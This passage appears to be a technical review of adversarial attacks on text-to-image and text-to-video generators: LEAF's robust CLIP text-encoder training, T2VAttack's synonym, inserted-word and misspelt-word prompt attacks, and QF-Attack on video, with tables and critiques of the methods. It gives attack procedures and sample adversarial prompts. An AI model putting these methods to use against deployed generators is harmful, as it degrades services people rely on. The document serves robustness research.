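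The number of tests doesn't depend on the caption's length, so a graphics processor can handle a batch of 128 captions in two passes of 6,400 texts each. Charmer, an earlier search by some of the same researchers, tests every position in the caption and then every character at the most promising positions. Its number of tests therefore varies with caption length, which makes captions harder to process in batches.

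The table compares them on a small CLIP model after one pass through the training data. Charmer-1 and Charmer-20 keep 1 and 20 promising positions, respectively. Accuracy measures how well the model classifies news articles that each contain one adversarial edit.

| Attack used in training | Seconds per batch | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Charmer-20 | 118.2 | 60.2% |
| Charmer-1 | 15.2 | 60.2% |
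| LEAF, 50 places | 3.2 | 59.8% |
| LEAF, 20 places | 1.8 | 58.3% |

The full training run goes through 80,000 captions 30 times, which is 18,750 batches. At these speeds, the attacks alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF's 50 places and almost 26 days with Charmer-20. Using LEAF's weaker attack barely lowers accuracy.

### Classification and image search

AG-News contains news articles in four categories. CLIP can sort them without special training by comparing each article's vector with the vectors of four pictures, one per category. In the table, Charmer-20 changes one character in each article and may create new words. The robust image encoder comes from FARE, an earlier method that trains encoders to tolerate small pixel changes.

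| Image encoder | Text encoder | No attack | One character changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary | LEAF | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Robust | LEAF | 78.0% | 63.2% |

The headline rise in accuracy under attack, from 44.5% to 63.3% (63.2% in the detailed results), was measured with the robust image encoder. With an ordinary image encoder, the gain is about 15 points. Training on random errors alone, without searching for harmful misspellings, achieved more than half of the larger gain, bringing accuracy under attack to 54.4%.

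LEAF reduces performance mainly on tasks involving images. CLIP classifies ImageNet photographs by comparing each one with the text vectors of the class names, so changing the text encoder can affect accuracy there too. With the ordinary image encoder, LEAF lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 73.4%.

The rule against new words reduces this loss of accuracy. With the robust image encoder, accuracy on ImageNet was 74.7% before LEAF, 72.6% after training with the rule and 65.5% after training without it. Without the rule, the encoder has to give "beer" the same vector as "bear", so it loses useful distinctions between words. A check on ten ImageNet classes found that their text vectors had moved closer together.

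To test image search, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used 1,000 MS-COCO captions as queries and altered them to resemble an unrelated sentence, such as one about a pyramid. The table shows how often the correct image ranked first for three sizes of CLIP, before and after retraining.

| CLIP model | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 49.1% → 48.7% | 37.3% → 45.1% | 30.7% → 40.2% |
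| ViT-H/14 | 58.6% → 56.8% | 47.8% → 53.0% | 39.3% → 49.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 60.6% → 56.0% | 47.9% → 52.3% | 37.5% → 48.7% |

With two edits, retraining recovers about 10 points. The largest model lost 4.6 points on correctly spelt queries, so retraining might not be worthwhile for a service whose users rarely make damaging errors. The retrained models also have a robust image encoder, so LEAF may not account for all of the gain or all of the loss.

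### What happens to the pictures

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then put the retrained encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, replacing both of SDXL's encoders. They ran a new Charmer-20 attack on each version, using only the text encoders and keeping to the rule about new words. These are the average CLIP scores for MS-COCO captions.

| Edits | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
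|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 0.310 | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.283 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.252 | 0.247 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.226 | 0.215 | 0.247 |
| 4 | 0.174 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.225 |

LEAF helps, but three edits to a prompt lower the retrained SDXL's score about as far as two edits lower the original's. In the published examples with two edits, the original Stable Diffusion drew a footballer instead of a bear and a lizard instead of a woman on skis. The retrained version drew the wrong subject less often.

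LEAF gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost no benefit when a prompt contains a single typing error. It raised the score by 0.004 on MS-COCO and lowered it slightly on Flickr30k, from 0.307 to 0.304. But the text vectors became far more stable. On MS-COCO, one edit moved the original encoder's vector by 0.44 and the retrained encoder's by 0.13.

One likely reason is that LEAF trains the summary vector, while Stable Diffusion reads the full sequence of vectors. Retraining may have protected the summary of the whole prompt better than the vector for a misspelt "bicycle". Training with an objective that compares all the vectors would test this, but matching the two sequences wouldn't be straightforward because an edit can change the number of tokens and shift later words to new positions.

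### Attacks that LEAF doesn't cover

LEAF trains only against character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out attacks that replace whole tokens because these often change the meaning of the text. They cite Hou and colleagues, who found that 56.5% of their own attacks on text classifiers changed the meaning. LEAF has not been tested against the words that ATM and MMP-Attack add, and there is little reason to expect much protection, since the encoder should respond to real words.

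The image and text encoders were also trained separately, so an attacker who changes a picture and its text together might still succeed. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) includes "bi-level" attacks on CLIP, which appear to change both. But the paper limits text changes to a numerical distance of 0.0002, which suggests that the attacks alter vectors rather than letters. A misspelt word can move a vector much further, so robustness to these attacks doesn't establish robustness to misspellings.

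*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) examines how typing errors, shortened queries, synonyms and paraphrases affect CLIP's image rankings. *RT2I-Bench* compares prompt attacks on image generators by effectiveness, transfer and stealth.

Training an encoder to tolerate misspellings could also cause trouble when the user wants a misspelling in the image. *Imag-Eval* (2026) tested image generators on drawing text with deliberate typing errors, and in 30% of the failures it examined, the generators drew a different misspelling. Those failures have more to do with drawing letters than with understanding the prompt, but an encoder that gives "bicycle" and "bicycke" the same vector would make them harder to fix.

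## T2VAttack: a score-based attack on video generators

Unlike a picture, a video of a running horse has to show the horse moving. T2VAttack, which Li and colleagues first posted in December 2025, can target either the content of a video or its motion. One version searches for small prompt edits that change what the video shows, and another searches for edits that reduce how much it moves. Like RIATIG, T2VAttack is query-based, so the attacker needs neither the generator's weights nor its text encoder.

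The tests cover four generators. ModelScope extends Stable Diffusion with layers that link the frames of a clip. The other three are newer and use transformers. The largest, HunyuanVideo, has 13 billion parameters.

| Generator | Text encoder | Frames | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 16 | 720 × 480 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 16 | 256 × 256 |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 49 | 426 × 240 |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 49 | 512 × 320 |

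Every clip lasts about two seconds and takes 25 denoising steps. The paper may have swapped the first two resolutions, since ModelScope normally makes 256 × 256 videos and CogVideoX makes 720 × 480 ones.

### Two scores for a video

The semantic score comes from ViCLIP, a version of CLIP for video that Wang, He and colleagues (2023) introduced in *InternVid*. They started from CLIP's trained encoders and continued training on short video clips with captions. T2VAttack takes the cosine similarity between ViCLIP's vector for the original prompt, X, and its vector for the video that the edited prompt, X′, produces:

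$$f_s=\cos\big(E_t(X),E_v(G(X'))\big)$$

As with CLIP, even good matches have similarities far below 1, so Li and colleagues divide each similarity by 0.364, the top of the reference range in *VBench*, a benchmark for video generators by Huang, He and colleagues (2024). On the resulting scale of 0 to 100, a score of 81.1 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.295, and 56.0 to about 0.204.

ViCLIP probably learned more about objects than about movement. Software wrote its training captions, either by describing only the middle frame of a clip or by describing frames separately and then summarising the descriptions. ViCLIP can still recognise many actions, but some of them, such as swimming, are easy to guess from a single frame.

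The motion score uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves between one frame and the next. A point that moves 4 pixels across and 3 pixels down has a flow of length 5. A neural network called RAFT estimates the flow, and the score adds up its intensity, ρ, over all neighbouring pairs among the T frames:

$$f_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1}\rho\big(G(X')_\tau,\,G(X')_{\tau+1}\big)$$

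Li and colleagues cap the total at 10 and multiply it by 10 to get the score. A four-frame clip with intensities of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 between frames has a total of 4.0 and a score of 40. The cap hides some changes, since a fall in the total from 25 to 12 would leave the score at 100.

A longer clip also adds more terms to the sum. HunyuanVideo's average motion score was 35.1 with 17 frames, 49.3 with 25, 72.2 with 49 and 72.5 with 97. It's therefore unwise to compare the motion scores of a 16-frame generator with those of a 49-frame one, although you can compare the same generator's scores before and after an attack.

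Motion needs its own score because a completely still video can score well on smoothness and consistency, as Huang and colleagues point out. It could also do well on the semantic score if it showed the right objects.

### Swapping in synonyms

T2VAttack-S, the substitution attack, adapts a method from research on text classifiers. It first measures how much each word matters by replacing the word with a placeholder and generating a new video:

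$$s_i=f(G(X))-f(G(X_{\setminus x_i}))$$

Here f is whichever score the attacker wants to lower. Suppose "a panda cooking in the kitchen" scores 80, and the score falls to 45 without "panda" and to 68 without "kitchen". The importance of "panda" is then 35 and that of "kitchen" is 12, so the attack starts with "panda".

T2VAttack starts with the most important word in the prompt and looks up its synonyms in WordNet. It discards those that are a different part of speech or have a similarity below 0.8. SentenceTransformer measures this similarity by comparing short stretches of text around the word. The generator then makes a video for each remaining synonym. If any synonym pushes the score below a threshold (50 for the semantic score, 10 for motion), the attack picks the one that keeps the prompt closest to the original and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next most important word, making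 up to three replacements. On ModelScope, this took an average of 34.3 queries per prompt.

Some of the resulting edits are tiny. "A sushi chef rolling sushi" became "a sushi chef roll sushi", and "a bigfoot walking in the snowstorm" became "a bigfoot walk in the snowstorm". A person would understand both as the original request with a grammatical error, so they are convincing examples of adversarial prompts.

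Other substitutions are less convincing because WordNet lists synonyms for every meaning of a word. A kangaroo "boxing" with another kangaroo became a kangaroo "package", and "a car slowing down to stop" became "a railway slow down to end". In another prompt, "panda" became "ailurus", the scientific name for the red panda's genus, so a generator that drew a red panda would have followed the new prompt.

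A stricter similarity limit would have weakened the attack only slightly. On ModelScope, the semantic score fell by 24.2 points with a limit of 0.9 and by 25.5 with a limit of 0.5. But a stricter limit might not remove the wrong meanings, because it would rely on the same kind of model that accepted "package".

### Putting a random word first

T2VAttack-I, the insertion attack, draws 64 random words from a list of 74,495 correctly spelt ones, without analysing the prompt. It puts each word in front of the prompt, generates a video, and keeps the word that gives the lowest score. Successful prompts include "bouillabaisse a squirrel eating a burger" and "marmot close up of grapes on a rotating table".

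An attacker can also add words in stages. The search keeps the best k₁ of q₁ first words, tries q₂ second words with each of them, and so on, for a total of

$$Q=q_1+k_1q_2+k_2q_3+\dots$$

For example, trying 16 first words, keeping four and testing 12 second words with each takes 16 + 4 × 12 = 64 queries. On ModelScope, this lowered the semantic score by 29.8 points, compared with 25.1 for a single word with the same number of queries. Keeping only the best of the 16 and trying 48 second words with it lowered the score slightly more, by 30.1 points.

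A variant called T2VAttack-I++ misspells the winning word. It tries 16 random misspellings, which brings the total to 80 queries. It turned "perforate" into "peraf9raie" and "diffuser" into "dIffsuer". The misspelling is meant to hide the added word's meaning from human readers, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that software can detect and correct such changes. People would probably notice them too, since "peraf9raie" looks at least as odd at the start of a sentence as "perforate".

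### Results on four generators

The table shows average scores before and after each attack. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Score | Generator | No attack | Synonyms (S) | Added word (I) | Misspelt word (I++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | ModelScope | 81.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| Semantic | CogVideoX | 79.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 62.3 |
| Semantic | Open-Sora | 80.1 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 60.4 |
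| Semantic | HunyuanVideo | 83.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 67.1 |
| Motion | ModelScope | 45.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 16.9 |
| Motion | CogVideoX | 83.6 | 29.3 | 20.7 | 33.3 |
| Motion | Open-Sora | 67.9 | 19.4 | 5.5 | 19.2 |
| Motion | HunyuanVideo | 72.1 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 50.0 |

Insertion lowered the semantic score by 21.4 to 30.1 points and substitution by 24.2 to 27.1. The effect on motion was larger. Adding one word left ModelScope's videos almost still, lowering their average motion score from 45.2 to 3.4.

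Insertion also kept the prompt closer to the original than substitution did, by both of the paper's measures. In the semantic attacks, the normalised Levenshtein similarity was 0.91 for insertion and 0.78 or 0.79 for substitution, and the similarity in meaning was about 0.90 for insertion and about 0.82 for substitution.

The comparison between the two methods was uneven, though, because substitution stops as soon as the semantic score falls below 50, while insertion always uses all 64 queries and keeps the lowest score. When Li and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold to 30, substitution's average drop on ModelScope grew from 24.4 to 29.4 points, a larger drop than inserting a single word produced.

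It's hard to tell from the semantic scores how bad the attacked videos were. A score of 56 could mean that a typical video shows the wrong subject, or the right subject in the wrong setting. Yang and colleagues dealt with this problem for images by scoring pictures of one object against captions naming another. An equivalent test for video would score each clip against another clip's prompt, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

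### More queries, more damage

The strength of the insertion attack depends heavily on how many words the attacker tries. These are the results on ModelScope.

| Words tried | Average drop in semantic score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 11.9 |
| 16 | 16.7 |
| 32 | 20.3 |
| 64 | 25.1 |

Each doubling adds about 4.4 points. Going from eight words back to one removes three doublings, or about 13 points, which leaves roughly no effect. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that a typical random word does little harm and that the attack works by finding unusual ones. Random characters were similarly harmless in QF-Attack's test on Stable Diffusion.

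The trend also shows no sign of levelling off at 64 queries, so an attacker with more time could probably do more damage. An evaluation that stops at 64 may therefore understate a generator's vulnerability.

Nouns are more common among the most damaging words than in the vocabulary as a whole, and so are verbs among the words that most damage motion. A noun gives the generator something else to draw, which may fully explain the damage in many cases. For example, "Marmot close up of grapes on a rotating table" could reasonably produce a marmot next to some grapes.

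The choice of vocabulary matters less than the number of queries. The average drop ranged from 20.6 points with the vocabulary of GPT-2, a language model, to 25.1 points with GloVe, the default word list.

### Which kinds of edit work

Li and colleagues tested four kinds of edits on ModelScope to decide which to use in the attack. They made the edits either at the start of the prompt or at its most important word. The table shows the average drop in the semantic score.

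| Edit | At the first word | At the most important word |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a random word | 25.1 | 23.3 |
| Substitute a random word | 4.0 | 21.6 |
| Delete the word | 2.4 | 21.8 |
| Swap the word with another | 3.3 | 7.9 |

Deleting the most important word does a lot of damage, but this is hardly a failure of the generator, since the video shouldn't show a panda if the prompt no longer mentions one. Li and colleagues leave deletion out of the attack because it changes the prompt too noticeably, especially at important words. Randomly replacing the important word can also change what the prompt asks for, and T2VAttack-S limits this by allowing only synonyms.

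The evidence is weaker for the conclusion that insertion is effective anywhere while the other edits depend on targeting the right word. The figure for insertion at the start is the best of 64 attempts, whereas deleting the first word involved no search because there is only one way to do it.

The result for substituting the first word is especially odd because most of the benchmark's prompts begin with "a" or "an". Substituting "marmot" for the first word of "a panda cooking in the kitchen" gives "marmot panda cooking in the kitchen", while inserting it gives "marmot a panda cooking in the kitchen". The two prompts differ only by an article, yet the average drop is 4.0 points for substitution and 25.1 for insertion. The paper doesn't state how many random words the substitution test tried. If it tried only one or two per prompt, the gap would mostly reflect how many words each test tried.

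The position of an inserted word made a moderate difference. The drop was 25.1 points at the start of the prompt, 21.6 in the middle and 20.0 at the end. Li and colleagues find it surprising that the start worked best, even better than just before the most important word. This may be because ModelScope uses CLIP's text encoder, in which a word can change only the vectors that come after it. T5 has no such restriction, so comparing positions on CogVideoX or Open-Sora, which use T5, would test this explanation.

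### Does prompt rewriting protect HunyuanVideo?

Insertion worked less well on HunyuanVideo than on any other generator. Li and colleagues attribute this to its prompt rewriting, in which a language model rewords the prompt before the generator receives it.

A rewriter could plausibly remove a stray "marmot" from the front of a prompt about grapes. It would have more trouble correcting "a ailurus drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris", because the strange word is the subject of the sentence and nothing in the prompt shows which word it replaced. The semantic scores fit this account. Substitution lowered HunyuanVideo's score by 24.2 points, almost the same as the 24.4-point drop for ModelScope, while insertion lowered HunyuanVideo's score by only 21.4.

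The motion scores fit this explanation less well. Substitution reduced motion by 49% on HunyuanVideo and by at least 65% on the other three models, even though rewriting supposedly lets substitutions through. Something else must contribute, perhaps HunyuanVideo's size, training or text encoder. Running the attack with rewriting switched off would help test this, but the paper includes no such comparison. It also doesn't explain how rewriting was set up in the experiments, which ran HunyuanVideo through Diffusers, a general software library.

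### What 64 queries cost

The insertion attack's 64 queries are far fewer than the 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that Maus and colleagues allow for each search on Stable Diffusion. But each query produces a video, and Li and colleagues write that HunyuanVideo can take up to 50 minutes to make one at its highest quality. At that speed, the insertion attack would take about 53 hours to find one adversarial prompt, and the substitution attack, which uses 34.3 queries, would take about 29 hours. Running the insertion attack once on each of the benchmark's 157 prompts would take 8,373 hours, almost a year.

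The actual experiments needed much less computation because they used two-second clips at 512 × 320, generated on two RTX 3090 graphics cards. If each clip took two minutes, for illustration, the 64 queries would take just over two hours. In the insertion attack, no video depends on the results of the others, so an attacker with 64 machines could generate them all at once. The substitution attack can't generate all its videos at once because it has to rank the words before it can try any synonyms.

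An attacker who wanted to spoil long, detailed videos would probably search for a prompt using short, low-resolution videos and hope that it still worked at full quality. Li and colleagues tested part of this assumption and found that changing HunyuanVideo's resolution or number of denoising steps altered its average semantic score by less than two points. But they used unaltered prompts, so the test doesn't establish that an adversarial prompt would remain effective at full quality.

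### Prompts chosen for high scores

Li, Min and colleagues (2025) built their own set of prompts because current generators handle many existing ones badly, and an attack can't do much visible damage to a video that is already poor. They combined prompts from VBench with new ones written by the language model GPT-4o. They then kept only the prompts that ranked among the highest-scoring for all four generators, which left 105 for the semantic attack and 52 for the motion attack. They released the set publicly as *T2VAttackBench*.

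The selection changed the starting scores considerably. CogVideoX's average semantic score rises from 65.5 on VBench to 79.8 on the new set, and its motion score rises from 46.8 to 83.6.

Choosing prompts this way could exaggerate an attack's effect. Some prompts will have been chosen because the generator happened to produce an unusually good video, and their scores would tend to fall in a second run even without an edit. The tests of HunyuanVideo's settings suggest roughly how large that fall would be. Li and colleagues tried seven other combinations of resolution, frame count and denoising steps, and the average semantic score was below the default's 83.0 in all seven, but never by more than 2.6 points. Lucky first videos therefore probably account for only a small part of a drop of 20 to 30 points.

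The selection of prompts has a bigger effect on what the results mean. The results show how far an attack can lower the scores of prompts that all four generators handle well, such as a panda cooking or a raccoon playing a guitar. Ordinary prompts start with lower scores, so the average drop would probably be smaller.

### The missing test with new seeds

As with images, a search that keeps the lowest of 64 scores will favour starting noise that happens to lower the score, as well as wording that lowers it. Li and colleagues don't report how they set the seed or whether they retested the selected prompts with new seeds.

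If every added word were harmless and noise alone made the semantic score vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of 64 scores would still be about 12 points below the average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap would be about 23 points, nearly as large as the drop on ModelScope. If the search used the same seed throughout, the selected word might damage the video only with that seed.

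A simple control would be to generate 64 videos from the unaltered prompt with different seeds and keep the one with the worst score. The difference between that score and the attack's would show how much the added word contributes. The control matters even more for motion, because the amount of movement could easily vary a lot between videos from the same prompt.

Luck can't fully explain which words are the most damaging, because nouns are more common among them than in the vocabulary. The misspelt variant provides another clue, since it starts from the word selected by the first search.

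| Further attempts | Best drop with misspellings of the winning word | Best drop with new random words |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.8 | 11.9 |
| 16 | 19.8 | 16.7 |
| 32 | 23.3 | 20.3 |

Misspellings of the winning word beat the same number of unrelated words, so something about that word carries over to new videos. But the advantage is only 3 to 5 points. Either a misspelling destroys most of the word's meaning, or much of the original drop was luck. Rerunning the correctly spelt word with new seeds would show which.

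The scoring has a related weakness. ViCLIP scores are used both to choose the most damaging prompt and to report the final result, so the search may partly be finding videos that ViCLIP scores incorrectly. RIATIG avoided this by using one model to guide the search and another to score the results. In VBench, Huang and colleagues use ViCLIP's score for the overall match between video and text only as an "aiding metric". They check for objects with a detector and for human actions with a separate recognition model. To validate VBench, they also asked people to compare videos, generating five per prompt from each generator. Applying the same detector to T2VAttack's videos would show how often the panda is really missing, and human ratings would show how often viewers notice anything wrong.

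### When less motion isn't a failure

The motion score measures how much a video moves, not whether it moves correctly. The benchmark's motion prompts include "a car stuck in traffic during rush hour" and "a car slowing down to stop". A nearly still video could match the first well and the second partly. An edit can also make the prompt describe less movement. On HunyuanVideo, the attack put "snoozes" in front of "a dog playing in park", and a reader might well expect a sleeping dog.

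The search can lower the score without slowing the moving objects. Li and colleagues report that some prompts for CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo only shrank the moving objects or reduced the movement of the background. Suppose the flow intensity is an average over the whole picture. A car that fills 20% of the picture and moves 5 pixels per frame contributes 1.0 to the average. If the car fills only 5% of the picture and moves at the same speed, it contributes 0.25, so the score falls by three quarters. Dividing the flow by the size of the object, or measuring it only where a detector finds the object, would reduce how much the search gains from shrinking objects.

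Reducing motion can also change what the video shows. If "guavas a car turning a corner" produced a bowl of fruit, the motion score would be very low, but only because the car had gone. Li and colleagues therefore tried a second objective on ModelScope that penalises changes of content:

$$\hat f_t=f_t-\lambda\cos\big(E_v(SG(X)),\,E_v(G(X'))\big)$$

SG(X) is a still version of the original video, made by repeating its middle frame. A larger λ rewards videos that keep the original content without its movement. Increasing λ from 0 to 0.8 raised the motion score after the attack from 3.4 to 6.8, and the attacked video's similarity to the original from 67 to 86 out of 100.

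The attack can therefore keep much more of the content and still remove most of the movement. However, the similarity scores lack a baseline, because even two unattacked videos from the same prompt wouldn't score 100. If they typically scored 85, the second attack would have preserved the content about as well as changing the seed does.

*MEDUSA* (2026) suppresses movement by adding noise to the input picture of an image-to-video generator, rather than by changing a prompt. It traces still videos to the attention between frames, which determines how much each frame draws on the others. In a still video, the matrix of attention weights collapses to rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Since the weights in each row add up to one, the rows are identical, and every frame receives the same mixture of information. Comparing that matrix before and after a T2VAttack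 edit would show whether an added word can cause the same collapse or mostly makes the moving objects smaller.

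## The query-free attack tried on video generators

QF-Attack needs only a text encoder, so an attacker can use it against a video generator without making any videos. Li and colleagues tried this on the four generators they had attacked with T2VAttack, targeting each generator's own encoder: CLIP for ModelScope, T5 for CogVideoX and Open-Sora, and Llama for HunyuanVideo. As in the original attack, they added five characters to the prompt and tried greedy search, a genetic algorithm and projected gradient descent (PGD).

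The attack barely changed the videos. The table shows how many points each score fell, on a scale of 0 to 100. A negative number means the score rose. The last column gives the results for T2VAttack-I, which adds the most damaging of 64 random words.

| Score | Generator | Greedy | Genetic | PGD | T2VAttack-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | ModelScope | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 25.1 |
| Semantic | CogVideoX | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 24.7 |
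| Semantic | Open-Sora | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 30.1 |
| Semantic | HunyuanVideo | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 21.4 |
| Motion | ModelScope | 0.0 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 41.8 |
| Motion | CogVideoX | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 62.9 |
| Motion | Open-Sora | −4.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 | 62.4 |
| Motion | HunyuanVideo | −4.2 | −1.4 | −2.4 | 29.9 |

The largest semantic drop was 3.3 points, and motion rose in all six tests on Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo. The rises are unsurprising because QF-Attack's objective doesn't include motion.

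Even the small semantic drops may not all come from the attack. When Li and colleagues changed HunyuanVideo's resolution, frame count or number of denoising steps without changing the prompts, its semantic score fell by 1.1 points on average, more than it did under QF-Attack. On images, Zhuang and colleagues found that random characters lowered the CLIP score by 2%, and the semantic drops on video range from 0.5% to 4%. Li and colleagues don't report a control with five random characters, so it's unclear whether characters chosen using the encoder work any better on video than random ones.

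### Vectors that move without changing the video

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to a "fundamental decoupling" between the text encoder's vectors and the content of the video. They say the attack moved the prompt's vector without a corresponding change in the video.

The evidence comes from ModelScope, where the average embedding displacement was 0.23 with greedy search, 0.26 with the genetic algorithm and 0.14 with PGD. T2VAttack-I's words moved the embeddings a similar distance, 0.21 on average, but lowered the semantic score roughly eight to eleven times as much.

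They also tested whether the prompts whose vectors moved furthest lost the most points. For this they used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of items and d_i is the difference between item i's two ranks. A value of 1 means the orderings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and a value near 0 means they are nearly unrelated. For example, this table ranks the five attacks on long prompts from Xia and colleagues' retest on images, with 1 as the smallest value.

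| Attack | Displacement | Rank | Drop in CLIP score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF-Attack, greedy | 0.182 | 1 | 0.005 | 4 | 9 |
| PGD | 0.194 | 2 | −0.007 | 2 | 0 |
| QF-Attack, genetic | 0.203 | 3 | 0.000 | 3 | 0 |
| ATM | 0.219 | 4 | −0.013 | 1 | 9 |
| CAHS-Attack | 0.672 | 5 | 0.065 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ is 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. On ModelScope, the correlation between displacement and damage was 0.08 for greedy search and 0.01 for each of the other two. All three p-values were above 0.4, so correlations this large would often arise by chance if the two quantities were unrelated.

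### How a real link could stay hidden

The image example also shows how a low rank correlation can mislead. CAHS-Attack moved the vectors three times as far as any other attack and was the only one to do much damage. But the other four displacements are so similar that their order means little, and ranks don't reflect the size of CAHS-Attack's lead.

The same could have happened on ModelScope, because each correlation covers only the edits that one search produced. If those edits all moved the vectors about equally far, there was little variation in displacement for the damage to follow. For an ordinary correlation r, and assuming a straight-line relationship with even scatter, the correlation within a narrower range is

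$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

where u is the spread of displacements in the narrow range divided by their spread in the full range. If r is 0.6 across all kinds of edits and u is a quarter, r′ is only 0.18.

Random variation between videos would weaken the correlation further. For example, the true damage might have a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, while the random seed gives each video's score a standard deviation of 5. Because the measured drop is the difference between two videos' scores, its noise would have a standard deviation of about 7. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.16. Averaging several videos per prompt would reduce this noise.

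The number of prompts also limits what the test can detect. With the 105 prompts in the semantic set, a measured correlation of 0.08 is consistent with true values from about −0.1 to 0.3. The results therefore rule out a strong link within each search, but not a weak one.

These correlations compare different prompts, each with one suffix, but an attacker has one prompt and must choose among suffixes. The correlations don't measure whether suffixes that move that prompt's vector further also do more damage to the video. For some prompts, a suffix may move the vector far without spoiling the video, perhaps because the generator was trained on many similar scenes. Testing many suffixes on each prompt, including some that barely move the vector, would show whether larger moves do more damage.

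The comparison with T2VAttack-I is better evidence that how far an edit moves the vector is a poor guide to its effect, since edits that moved the vectors about equally far had very different effects. One likely reason is that they moved the vectors in different directions. Gibberish might move the vector in a direction that largely doesn't affect the denoising network, while "marmot" moves it towards marmots, even if the cosine similarity is the same in both cases.

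But "decoupling" is too strong a word. ModelScope's denoising network receives the prompt only through the text encoder, so T2VAttack-I's words can do damage only through the vectors the encoder produces. Li and colleagues also don't specify whether they measured CLIP's summary vector or the full sequence of vectors that the network receives. If they used the summary vector, part of the mismatch could come from differences between it and the full sequence.

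### Similar displacements did little to images too

The same attack doesn't reliably spoil images either, so its failure isn't specific to video. The table compares the percentage drops in the two image studies with those on ModelScope.

| Test | Greedy | Genetic | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, simple scenes (Zhuang and colleagues) | 8% | 27% | 18% |
| Images, short prompts (Xia and colleagues) | 1% | 8% | 6% |
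| Images, long prompts (Xia and colleagues) | 2% | 0% | −2% |
| Videos, ModelScope (Li and colleagues) | 4% | 3% | 3% |

The video and image percentages come from different scoring models, ViCLIP and CLIP respectively, so only large differences between them matter. ModelScope's results fall well within the range of the image retest. The original 27% is the unusual result, and it came from just 20 prompts.

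The displacements fit this pattern. In the retest by Xia and colleagues, QF-Attack and PGD moved the vectors by about 0.18 to 0.20 on long prompts, where they barely changed the pictures, and by 0.28 to 0.40 on short ones. The displacements of 0.14 to 0.26 for ModelScope mostly fall between or below these ranges, so a small effect is roughly what one would expect. This comparison is also rough, because the two studies attacked different CLIP models and a displacement of 0.2 in one may not be equivalent to 0.2 in the other.

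On images, the large effects came from altering letters inside words, which alone moved the vectors by 0.61 for long prompts and 0.77 for short ones. Nobody seems to have tried such encoder-guided edits on a video generator. The case for decoupling would be much stronger if three altered letters moved ModelScope's vectors that far and the video still showed the right scene. If the video no longer showed that scene, the problem would lie with five-character suffixes, not with attacking the encoder.

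### ModelScope's version of CLIP

QF-Attack may have failed on CogVideoX, Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo because they mainly use kinds of encoder other than CLIP. This can't fully explain its failure on ModelScope, which does use CLIP, though not the CLIP model that QF-Attack originally targeted.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) report in *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report* that the encoder is ViT-H/14 and that the denoising network started from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Zhuang and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion v1.4, which uses the smaller ViT-L/14 encoder. The ModelScope report also gives the text vectors a length of 768, which would fit the smaller encoder. But a copy of the released encoder's settings on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists a length of 1,024 and 23 layers. These fit ViT-H/14, so the 768 is probably a mistake.

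Stable Diffusion 2.1 is therefore the image generator most closely related to ModelScope, and QF-Attack had already performed poorly on it. When Yang and colleagues adapted QF-Attack to replace one object with another, attacks using five characters succeeded in 13.0% of images on v1.4 but only 1.1% on v2.1. Replacing an object is harder than spoiling an image, but the drop between versions suggests that part of the attack's failure on ModelScope comes from what ModelScope inherited from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

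MMP-Attack, an encoder-only method, succeeded on 86.4% of images with Stable Diffusion v2.1, so this kind of attack can control a Stable Diffusion model when it targets a particular object. Trying the same suffixes on ModelScope would directly test whether a video generator's output follows its text vectors less closely than an image generator's does.

An attacker could run a similar test with QF-Attack's own suffixes by adding each one to the same prompt on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and ModelScope, then scoring the picture and the video frames with the same CLIP model. The two generators use the same type of encoder, so if the scores dropped sharply for the pictures but not for the frames, that would suggest the difference comes from something about generating video.

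### One attempt against 64

QF-Attack chose one suffix per prompt without using any video output, while T2VAttack-I used 64 videos per prompt to find the word with the worst score. The comparison therefore shows the combined benefit of video feedback and repeated attempts.

Its own results suggest that the repeated attempts matter a great deal. On ModelScope, the best of eight words lowered the semantic score by 11.9 points and the best of 64 by 25.1. If one word in 13 lowered the score by 25 points and the others did nothing, the best of eight would lower it by about 12 points on average and the best of 64 by about 25, close to the real figures. This simple model predicts slightly too much damage for 16 and 32 words. In this model, a single untested word would lower the score by only about 2 points on average, much like QF-Attack's 2.3 to 3.3.

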